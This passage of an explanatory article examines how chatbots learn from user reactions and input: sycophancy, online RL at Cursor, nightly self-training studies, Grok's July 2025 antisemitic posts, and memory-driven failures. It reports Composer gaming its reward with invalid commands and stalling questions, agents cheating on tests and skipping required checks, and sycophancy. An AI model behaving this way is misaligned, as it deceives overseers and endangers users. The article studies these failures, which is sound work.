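After the incident, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and unsuitable personality as possible reasons to stop a launch, even if A/B tests looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy before release, take hands-on testing more seriously, sometimes invite volunteers to try models early, and announce even subtle updates and their known limitations. In its first post, it had promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

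The sycophancy scores for GPT-5 show that OpenAI developed a test and acted on it, but the company kept using people's preferences. GPT-5 came with a router, a program that decides whether the fast or the reasoning model should answer, and OpenAI trained the router continuously on signals that included users' preferences. This is a limited form of online learning, since the router chooses a model but does not write the reply.

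OpenAI also extended its tests to related harms. It worked with more than 170 mental health experts on an October 2025 update, which it says reduced replies that fell short of its standards by 65% to 80% (*Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*). OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. Silberling (2026) reported in *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* that it was still the company's highest-scoring model for sycophancy at the time.

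It is harder to tell whether OpenAI now lets bad test results stop a launch. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) covers an August update to ChatGPT's default models and includes simulated conversations with vulnerable users. In the difficult conversations about self-harm, 90.1% of GPT-5.6 Sol's replies complied with OpenAI's policy, down from 96.7% for the previous model. For emotional reliance, the share fell from 98.9% to 96.1%, which OpenAI considered comparable.

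OpenAI released the update because trials with real users had shown no increase in undesirable replies, and it promised to keep monitoring the update. As in April 2025, OpenAI gave a trial with users more weight than a less favourable result from before the release. But this time it checked the trial for harmful replies instead of relying on whether users liked the replies, and it published the unfavourable result. The report has no section on sycophancy, so it does not show whether the improvement in GPT-5 lasted.

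### Problems that better votes would not solve

Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend intervening earlier, when developers collect and prepare preference data. A developer could recruit a more representative group of people, check how often they reward agreement with false claims, and give those examples less weight. This would address the cause more directly than a penalty added later, although someone would have to decide which claims are false.

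Replacing human voters with an automated judge does not remove the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 attractive values, such as empathy and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophantic replies. They trained a small Llama model with judges whose instructions either emphasised or played down these values. After 1,000 training steps, emphasising the values had raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 2.95 percentage points compared with playing them down. Emphasising randomly chosen values raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others.

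Sycophancy can also increase after training. When the researchers placed a description of the user directly before a question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 6.97 percentage points across 14 models. This supports OpenAI's suspicion that memory contributed to the problem in some conversations. Testing a model only on questions without information about the user would miss this effect.

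## Learning every night from user reactions

Meta waited months between collecting BlenderBot 3's conversations and retraining it, and OpenAI's major updates to GPT-4o were also months apart. Some developers have since gone back to much faster updates. Most of them train on how people respond to a model's output rather than on what people write, so a troll's insult does not become text the model learns to produce. But updating this often leaves developers little time to check what the model has learned.

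### Code suggestions retrained within hours

The best-documented product is Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI. By July 2026 it belonged to SpaceXAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Cursor's Tab feature predicts a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. According to Jain's *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025), the company released new versions of the Tab model throughout the day and trained on users' responses to them. Each cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours, and the model handled over 400 million requests a day.

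In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25. A suggestion with a 40% chance earns 0.15 on average, and one with a 10% chance earns −0.15, so the model learns to show only the first.

In the weighted loss, y is the model's own suggestion and w is the reward, which can be negative. Besides their commercial advantage, frequent updates reduce the usual danger of negative weights, because each new version supplies fresh data. When a suggestion becomes rare, it appears less often in that data, so training lowers its probability less.

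The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the second figure is a relative increase, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the gain came from showing fewer unwanted ones.

Jain doesn't describe any test that a new version of Tab must pass before it reaches users, but Cursor does describe one for Composer, its coding agent, which edits files and runs commands by itself. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) reports that Cursor can release an improved version as often as every five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from people's work with the current version, converts their responses into rewards and adjusts the model. It then runs automatic tests on the new version and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. In A/B tests of Composer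 1.5, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often.

The company's account doesn't mention any test for safety or abusive language. Abuse is a possible danger even in a program that writes code, because the insecure-code experiments showed that training on insecure code can make a model harmful on other subjects. Programmers who accept insecure code because it runs would be rewarding the model for writing it.

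Composer also learned to exploit the scoring. The developers had discarded examples in which the agent issued an invalid command, so it learned to avoid bad scores by issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions. The developers corrected both faults, and caught the second by monitoring how often Composer edited code. Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are less likely to succeed in real use than in a simulation, because people who need their work done will notice, which is a good argument when users can see the failure.

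Other developers can now copy the approach. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, a tutorial for open-source training software, describes sending each updated model back to users for more feedback. It recommends an A/B test before full deployment to see whether users accept the new model's suggestions more often. Like OpenAI's A/B test in April 2025, this test measures much the same thing that the training rewarded.

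### Learning from experience without ratings

Ten years after Tay, Microsoft's researchers proposed another way for models to learn from their use. Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, describe a cycle that needs no votes or reward model:

1. The model works on tasks, and the developer collects a record of what it did and what happened.
2. The model reads these records and writes notes on what it can learn from them.
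3. A frozen copy of the model, the teacher, receives the notes. The version in training, the student, does not. Training moves the student's predictions towards the teacher's.
4. The updated student goes back to work, and the cycle starts again.

For each token, the loss in step 3 measures how far the student's probabilities p are from the teacher's probabilities q:

L = Σ p log(p / q)

The sum runs over all possible next tokens. Suppose a game has a hole on the left. The student gives "left" and "right" 50% each, while the teacher, which has a note about the hole, gives them 10% and 90%. The loss is 0.51. If the student moves to 20% and 80%, the loss falls to 0.04. Eventually the student avoids the hole without the note.

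The researchers tested the method on two text games, Frozen Lake and Sokoban, with Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The models won more often with each round, and on Frozen Lake one model's replies shrank to about 70% of their original length by the third round. These results show that the cycle can work when the feedback is reliable, as it is when a game reports that a move led into a hole. But a chatbot's users can write anything, and nobody in this method reviews the notes before training. If a user keeps insisting that insults are welcome, that claim might end up in the notes. Dong and colleagues did not test the method with real users or trolls.

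Two other methods from March 2026 learn from users' follow-up messages. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains a personal assistant while it is in use, drawing on its user's corrections, repeated questions and explicit feedback. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) compares the model's original reply with the one it would have written had it already seen the user's follow-up. Both methods could teach a model to correct its mistakes, but presumably also to be nastier if the follow-up asks for that.

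*User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) uses a simpler scheme based on keywords, counting "thanks" in the model's favour and "incorrect" against it. A misreading does limited damage because the scheme only updates a profile of the individual user. When training changes the model's own parameters over many rounds, however, misread thanks can ruin the model.

### A model that works by day and trains at night

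Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, a paper dated November 2026, follows small language models through many nightly updates. The models are versions of Qwen3 with 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters, small enough to run on a phone or laptop. Training leaves the original parameters alone and changes only a small set of added ones, called an adapter. The study covers 127 simulated "lives" of up to a year, most of them spent shopping in WebShop, a simulated online store. Each day has the same pattern:

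1. The model receives 30 shopping requests. For each, it searches the store and either buys something or runs out of time after 15 steps.
2. A simulated user reacts to the result in words.
3. A judge decides which attempts are good enough to become lessons.
4. At night, supervised fine-tuning makes the accepted attempts more likely. The training also repeats recent lessons.
5. In the morning, the model takes an exam of 50 tasks that it never trains on, with a score from 0 to 100.

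This is supervised learning in batches. The judge supplies the labels, and no person checks the training examples. In the weighted loss, y is the model's own attempt, and w is usually 1 if the judge accepts it and 0 if not.

The first experiment compared several judges over 14 days, with five lives per judge. The simulated user reacted plainly, for instance by saying "perfect" only after a fully correct purchase.

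| Judge | What it relies on | Average score on day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| True outcome | The store's own score for the purchase | 63.2 |
| Stated verdict | The user's intended reaction, read without error | 41.6 |
| The model itself | Its own steps and what it bought | 27.0 |
| The model itself, with feedback | The same, plus the user's words | 23.1 |
| No training | – | 14.2 |

The true outcome is an ideal that a deployed system would not have. Models that judged themselves learned almost as fast at first, with averages of 55 without the user's words and 45 with them after a week. By day 14, every one of these lives had fallen below its own score from day 7. (One life without feedback crashed early, so its average covers four.)

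Five more lives, in which the model judged itself with feedback, ran for a year. Their scores peaked at an average of 52 around day 6, then fell, never recovered, and ended at 5. A single life that learned from true outcomes ended at 61. Kongsilp also tried four adapter designs, some intended to protect what the model had already learned, but the scores still fell within two weeks.

Poor judgement is a likely cause, because between 17% and 47% of the self-judged lessons were failed attempts. But some of the difference could come from extra training. When any judge except the true outcome rejected a purchase, the model got a second try, and successful second tries also provided pairs for DPO training. Among the self-judging lives alone, the share of failed attempts was also only weakly related to the final score.

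The skill involved was also very narrow, since the models mostly learned to press "Buy Now". Before training, they bought something in only 19% of exam tasks. After 14 days of training scored by the true outcome, they bought something in 99%, but their purchases fitted the requests no better than before. The lives that collapsed had stopped buying. The score does not measure toxicity, and a perfectly polite model that never bought anything would get 0.

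### When thanks looks like success

Kongsilp's alternative was a separate small model that uses the user's request and reaction to classify each attempt as a success or failure. This model never trains during a life, so the shopping model cannot change how its attempts are judged. The first version worked fairly well with the plain user. The shopping models averaged 39.7 on day 14, although each had learned from at most seven lessons.

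In the next experiment, the simulated users behaved more like people. Some complained politely, some moved on without comment, and some gave up graciously. One user had asked for men's loafers and received nothing, but told the assistant "thank you so much for trying to help me" before leaving. The second version of the reader gave this reaction the highest possible score.

In three of the five lives, the model learned from one, two or three such reactions on the first night. By the next morning, the scores in those lives had dropped to between 0 and 3, and they never recovered. The other two lives reached 55 and 57. In this simulation, users mostly gave up when the model had bought nothing, so the false lessons taught it to buy nothing, which makes the score collapse.

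The third version first checks whether a reaction contains a clear verdict on the result, and scores the reaction only if it does. On reactions recorded in the earlier lives, it misclassified 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints as success, compared with 15.8% for the second version. However, it also recognised fewer plain acceptances, 59% instead of 70%.

Four of the five lives with this reader scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, close to the 63 of lives that learned from true outcomes. The fifth fell to 0 after learning from a single give-up on the first night. By day 60 the other four had also declined, to between 9 and 22, about the level of the self-judging models.

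Why they declined is unclear. At most 10% of their lessons were failures, but they received only about two lessons a day, compared with 20 or 21 for the lives with true outcomes. Kongsilp suggests limiting the lives with true outcomes to two lessons a day to test whether having so few lessons caused the decline. The good results of the first two weeks also call for some caution, because Kongsilp wrote the third reader's instructions after seeing the second one fail, and included an example almost identical to the loafers reaction.

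### Failures that customers cannot see

WebShop's simulated users always knew whether they had received the right product. In τ²-bench, a test of customer-service agents, the customer sees only the conversation, but success depends on changes in a database. One customer asked an agent to cancel all upcoming flights. The agent did not complete the task, but the customer thanked it and called the result perfect. The reader accepted the conversation as a lesson.

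The reader had interpreted the customer's words correctly, but the customer was wrong. Across both model sizes, only 89 of the 444 conversations it accepted had succeeded, so 80% of the training examples were failures. A better reader could not have fixed this, because the customers' words did not show whether the conversation had succeeded.

Over 30 days of learning from the reader's judgments, the larger model's success rate in the exams fell from 23% to 4%. It also fell to 13% when the model learned only from true successes, and with three runs for each judge, the difference between 4% and 13% could be chance. The gap was much clearer on airline tasks, where the models ended at 2% with the reader and 35% with true outcomes. The smaller model did slightly better overall with the reader (15%) than with true outcomes (13%), probably because it learned from few conversations and changed little.

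A model can lose abilities even when every lesson is correct, because the lessons cover some subjects more than others. When the models learned from true outcomes, about three quarters of the lessons came from airline tasks, where they succeeded most often. Their performance on telephone problems, which they never practised, fell in all six lives. A chatbot that trained mostly on friendly conversations might lose its ability to handle hostile ones in the same way, though Kongsilp did not test that.

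This result also limits the argument that real users will catch a model's tricks. Programmers can see whether their code runs, but they may not notice a security flaw in it.

### How errors compound

In a nightly system, each night's model produces the next day's data, so a bad lesson can affect the quality of later lessons. Let s be the share of attempts that succeed, a the share of successes that the judge accepts, and b the share of failures that it accepts. The share of failures among the lessons is then

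F = b(1 − s) / (as + b(1 − s))

The table applies this to a hypothetical judge that accepts half of all successes and one in ten failures. The model makes 30 attempts a day.

| Successful attempts | Good lessons | Bad lessons | Share of bad lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 12 | 0.6 | 5% |
| 15 | 7.5 | 1.5 | 17% |
| 6 | 3 | 2.4 | 44% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 64% |

The judge is equally accurate in every row. As the model gets worse, the judge has fewer successes and more failures to assess, so the next night's training data also gets worse. Improvement can also build on itself, because a better model produces cleaner training data. BlenderBot 3x, for example, improved over three rounds of training. The first nights are the riskiest, since an untrained model fails most of the time and has few good examples to outweigh a bad one.

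Kongsilp's data fit this description. Among the 97 WebShop lives that had learned at least once, those with a larger share of failures among their lessons tended to score lower on day 14. The rank correlation was −0.81, where −1 would mean that a larger share always went with a lower score. The correlation was −0.61 without the lives that learned from true outcomes.

Some of this correlation is circular, because a collapsed model can produce only failed attempts. The first night is a better test, since all the lives started at about the same level. Of the 20 lives that used the separate reader, seven learned from a failed attempt that night, and six of those ended with a score between 0 and 3. Of the other 13, only one ended below 28, and it had never learned from anything.

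A developer could stop many of these collapses by testing each new version and restoring the old one if the score drops. Kongsilp gave the models frequent exams but did not use the results to reject updates. An overnight drop to nearly 0 would be easy to catch, but the slow decline of the four successful lives would be harder to detect, because they lost less than one point a night on average and a single exam task is worth two points. A developer who compared each version only with the previous one would probably have approved nearly all of these updates, so the developer would also need to compare each version with a much older one.

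It is unclear how far these findings apply to large chatbots. The study has one author, Kongsilp, who tested very small models, with three to five lives in most conditions. The users were simulated, and Kongsilp designed some of them. Larger models may judge their own work better, and real customers may be more or less polite than the simulated ones. But the code and data are public, so others can check the results.

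### Safety after repeated updates

Other studies have measured whether repeated learning makes models less safe. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025), two 7-billion-parameter models generated their own coding tasks and trained for 200 steps on their attempts to solve them. Every ten steps, the researchers gave the models harmful requests from a standard test. The share of safe responses trended clearly downward.

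The training tasks were about programming and involved no trolls, which supports the idea that a model can gradually lose its caution while learning something harmless. But at least one of the models had received only pre-training, so the experiment does not show how quickly a commercial chatbot would lose its safety training. It also measured whether the models went along with harmful requests, not whether they insulted ordinary users.

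Safety can decline even if the model's parameters never change, because many agents store notes from earlier tasks and consult them later. Shao and colleagues added to a large coding model's prompt strategies it had drawn from three rounds of programming work. Its refusal rate on requests for harmful code fell from 99.4% to 54.4%.

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect in seven models whose notes came only from harmless tasks. On a test of harmful web tasks, GPT-4o's rate of unsafe behaviour rose from 37% to 51%, and that of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 17% to 22%. When the researchers replaced the notes with extra instructions of the same length, the rates fell to 38% and 17%, so the content of the notes caused the increase, not the longer prompts.

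Zhao and colleagues explain that such notes record how to complete tasks and contain no examples of when to refuse. Adding notes about refusals made the agents safer, but they also refused harmless requests, much as the small BlenderBot 3 did after training on canned replies. A developer who tests only a newly trained model, without the notes it will use in practice, would miss this problem.

For models that do get retrained, *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on mathematics problems, film reviews or code made two 7-billion-parameter models more vulnerable to harmful requests. The damage was greater when the data also contained harmful examples. A safety test before each release would help, but *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) points out that a good average can hide a serious loss of safety on a small share of prompts. If a model handles 95 prompts as well as before and five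 much worse, its average barely changes, but trolls will look for those five.

It may be possible to prevent much of this loss during training. In *Learning to Stay Safe*, Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026) continually estimate how risky the training is and restrict changes to the model when the risk is high. They report that models with 3 to 8 billion parameters stayed safe and still learned their new tasks, even when some of the training data was hostile. To protect a chatbot that retrains every night, the method would have to keep working over hundreds of consecutive updates and detect harmful behaviour even when users had approved of it.

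## Grok in July 2025: toxic posts in the model's input, not its training data

Users can influence what a model writes even if it never trains on their messages, because its replies also depend on the text it is given. On 8 July 2025, the chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages and praise for Hitler on the social network X. Its developer, then called xAI, blamed instructions that had made Grok follow the posts it was answering, not the language model itself. If that is right, checking the training data would not have prevented the posts.

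### What happened

People on X can write "@grok" in a post, and Grok replies in public. On Friday 4 July, Elon Musk, who controls both xAI and X, announced that Grok had improved significantly. Over the weekend, xAI changed the system prompt to tell Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if they were well substantiated, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). A second change followed at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on Monday.

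In July 2025, Grok claimed that a woman in a screenshot was celebrating the deaths of white children in the Texas floods, and hinted that her supposed surname, Steinberg, explained it. When a user asked which 20th-century figure could best deal with the problem, Grok named Hitler. It also called itself "MechaHitler", after a video game character. Neo-Nazi accounts goaded it into recommending a second Holocaust, but Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that some of the Nazi references came without such prompting.

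xAI disabled the public replies at about 3:13 p.m. on Tuesday, 16 hours after the second change, and deleted many of the posts. The visible result was much like Tay's, since a chatbot on the same social network again praised Hitler in public and its developer took it offline after about 16 hours.

### xAI's explanation

xAI apologised on the night of 11 July and blamed the second change. *Groks instructies*, a Dutch web page, reproduces the statement at length. In it, xAI explained that an update to the code around the model had added an outdated set of instructions to Grok's input. Its staff then ran ablations, which means removing parts of a system to see whether its behaviour changes, and singled out three lines:

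- Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- It should understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its response.
- It should reply "just like a human" and keep the reply engaging.

xAI described two main effects. To be engaging, Grok sometimes ignored its "core values" and gave unethical or controversial opinions. It also put more weight on earlier posts in the thread than on responding responsibly, so it reinforced any hate speech that was already there.

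Only the second effect depends on what users have written. xAI's instruction to be engaging and unafraid to offend could produce an offensive answer even to a neutral question. xAI did not estimate how many of the posts each effect caused. The second effect could also build on itself, because a hateful reply from Grok becomes one of the earlier posts it reads when the next user tags it.

xAI said it normally tests each new model by itself, and then tests it again with Grok's system prompt and tools against the kinds of people who use X. But the faulty update changed the surrounding code and not the model, so it may not have gone through the same tests. Afterwards, xAI deleted the instructions, simulated the threads that had triggered the bad replies, and added monitoring and further checks before release.

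### What outsiders could check

This account comes from xAI, the company responsible, and outsiders could check only parts of it. xAI published its new system prompt, but its statement gave no results from the ablations. The company did not answer questions from NPR or PolitiFact (2025). To test the account independently, researchers would need the same version of Grok and the complete input for each reply. They could then run the original threads with and without the three lines and compare the answers.

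xAI's claim that no other service using its models was affected is a point in its favour. Gold's *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts* reports that users could still talk to Grok in a private tab after the public replies stopped. If the same model behaved normally there, the model alone cannot explain the posts. But xAI did not publish a comparison of the two services.

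The timing raises some doubt about xAI's explanation. The Daily Dot reported that users had found strange Grok posts dating back to 5 July, two days before the update that xAI blamed. Those posts may have come from the weekend's instruction about politically incorrect claims, which closely resembles one of the three lines. xAI removed that instruction on the same Tuesday that it disabled the bot, so it's impossible to separate the effects of the two changes by date.

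Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist antisemitic posts* quotes the historian Angus Johnston, who called the explanations from xAI and Musk "easily falsified" and disputed that users had simply manipulated Grok. Before xAI published its account, the computer scientist Talia Ringer suspected an early release of Grok 4, the next model, and thought a fix would probably require retraining, as Value The Markets' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments* reports. xAI's first statement, quoted by CBS News, also mentioned updating the model "where training could be improved".

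The input probably contributed, since an instruction to match a thread's tone could plausibly cause hateful replies in hateful threads. But even perfect ablations would show only that the instructions triggered the posts, not where Grok had learned to write antisemitic jokes. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that the posts did not surprise him, because language models initially train on unfiltered online data.

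### One hostile post, two routes

A model's weights are its parameters, not the weights w in the loss formula. Its input is the text it receives before it writes a reply. In the notation p(y | x), training changes p, which is how the model turns any input into probabilities, while a new message changes only x.

Suppose someone on X writes that the residents of a new refugee hostel are "vermin". The post can reach a chatbot through its training data or its input.

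In the first, another user tags the chatbot under the post and asks whether that is fair. The software combines the system prompt, the thread and the question into one input, which the model continues. Because the input now contains "vermin", an instruction to match the thread's tone makes the word more likely to appear in the reply. A single post can have this effect within seconds. If somebody asks about the hostel in a different thread, the post is not in the input and the model answers as it would have before. The developer can end the post's influence by removing it from the input.

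In the second case, the developer adds the post to a training file as text to imitate. The model doesn't change until its next update, and one post among millions will then alter the weights only slightly. But if hundreds of accounts post the same thing, the updated model may become noticeably more likely to write "vermin" to people who never saw any of those posts. Deleting the posts from X won't undo this, so the developer has to retrain the model or restore its earlier weights.

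A reviewer who reads the training file can keep toxic posts out of the training data, but doesn't see the ones in the threads the chatbot answers. To block those too, the reviewer would have to read every thread before the chatbot replied, which is hardly practical for a service that replies in seconds. A filter on the replies can catch abuse from either source. xAI announced on 8 July that it had taken action to block hate speech before Grok posts it.

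Deleted posts can also reach a model's input through what other people wrote about them. Soon after the launch of Grok 4, xAI found that the model searched the web when people asked for its surname, because it didn't have one. The search found the "MechaHitler" meme, which came from people's jokes about an earlier Grok's posts, and the model gave that as its name. By xAI's account, no training was involved. xAI then added a line to the prompt telling Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity (Willison, 2025).

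### Saved memory

Text in the input normally stops affecting the model when the conversation ends, but many assistants now save some of it. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude extract facts and preferences from a conversation and usually insert them as text into the system prompt of later ones. If a user mentions being vegetarian, the assistant can suggest suitable recipes the following week, even though its weights haven't changed.

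This is similar to Mitsuku's separate file for each user, except that a saved sentence can affect an answer on any subject. If a user tells an assistant that the hostel's residents are vermin and the assistant saves the remark, it will be in the input a month later when the same user asks for help with a letter to the council. Other users are unaffected unless they share the memory or the developer later trains on it.

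*Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) gives a milder example. A user insists that throwing belongings away is never right and asks for a way to keep everything. The assistant records this preference in the user's profile, then relies on the note in a later chat, where it has no access to the original conversation.

Several recent studies have found that saved memory changes harmful behaviour. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) reports that harmless personal memories raised the rate at which models complied with harmful requests by between 15.8% and 243.7%, compared with versions without memory. These are relative increases, so a rate of 10% would rise to between 11.6% and 34.4%.

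Pulipaka and colleagues tested 18 models on questions where memory could lead to sycophancy, and the median failure rate was 97%. That figure is a poor guide to ordinary use, because they had searched for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) found that models with memory systems were more sycophantic than models that simply received the earlier chats, and that much of the increase came from the step that extracts memories by summarising what the user said.

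*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can happen. In the experiments, a user asked an AI agent to stop requesting confirmation during a minor task, such as deleting an old to-do file. The agent wrote a note about the request, and the researchers gave that note to the same model in a new session with a much riskier task. In one simulated case, the agent sent a $1.2 million payment run to an unverified account.

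They also tested notes from users who wanted kindness, users who wanted strict criticism, and programmers who had asked the agent to update outdated tests. The table shows some of the largest effects, all in versions of Anthropic's Claude.

| Behaviour | Model | Without memory | With the model's own notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took a risky action without the necessary check | Sonnet 4.6 | under 1% | 66–81% |
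| Preferred the user's weaker poem | Sonnet 4.6 | 21% | 55% |
| Found flaws in sound arguments | Opus 4.7 | about 1% | 60% |
| Cheated on programming tests that contradicted their instructions | Opus 4.8 | 29% | 74% |

Other effects were smaller. For example, Sonnet 4.6 missed 22.0% of errors in users' mathematics when it had no memory and 29.3% when it had notes from users who had asked for kindness.

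A filter for malicious text would not have helped, because neither the users nor the notes were malicious. A model judge rated 93% of 599 notes about confirmation as broader than the user's instruction, so a reviewer might notice that a note was too general. But those ratings did not consistently predict how often the agents acted unsafely. Agents also overgeneralised from full transcripts of the earlier session, though usually less than from notes.

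These studies are good evidence that saved memory can cause harm without any change to the weights. They measured sycophancy, unsafe actions, cheating and compliance with harmful requests, but not how often the models insulted people, so they are not evidence about toxic language.

### What safety training can still do

Checking the training data does not control what a deployed model reads, but training does affect how the model responds to that input. For example, the small version of BlenderBot 3 became much safer in the same hostile conversations after Meta trained it on canned replies.

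For *@GrokSet*, Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) collected about 1.1 million posts from 182,707 threads on X between March and early October 2025. The most common subjects included wars, elections and vaccines. An automatic classifier flagged only 366 of Grok's replies (0.09%) as toxic, so Grok mostly did not repeat the hostility in those threads.

Three annotators read the flagged replies and found two common patterns. Some users had asked Grok to play a character. One, for instance, asked it to translate a politician's condolences into the style of Snoop Dogg with added swear words. Others had sworn at Grok, and it answered in the same tone. When one user asked about a dead animal's feet and then abused Grok, it gave a correct explanation of muscle proteins that was full of profanity.

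Grok was already copying a hostile tone before the July update that xAI blamed. One flagged reply calls a user a "dipshit" and refers to 17 March as "today". xAI described the July instructions as outdated, so similar ones may have been in use in March.

The 0.09% rate is probably too low, because X may have deleted the worst replies before the researchers could collect them. The classifier found no attacks on people's identity in a period that includes 8 July, so either the dataset lacks that day's antisemitic posts or the classifier missed them. Migliarini and colleagues had no version of Grok without safety training to compare against, so they could not show how much of the low rate came from training rather than from filters or deletions.

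Protection against one kind of input may not extend to another. In Liang and colleagues' experiments, Claude Fable 5 cheated barely more often when it had notes from earlier programming work. But after reading notes from users who wanted strict criticism, it claimed to find flaws in 53.9% of sound arguments, up from at most 4%.
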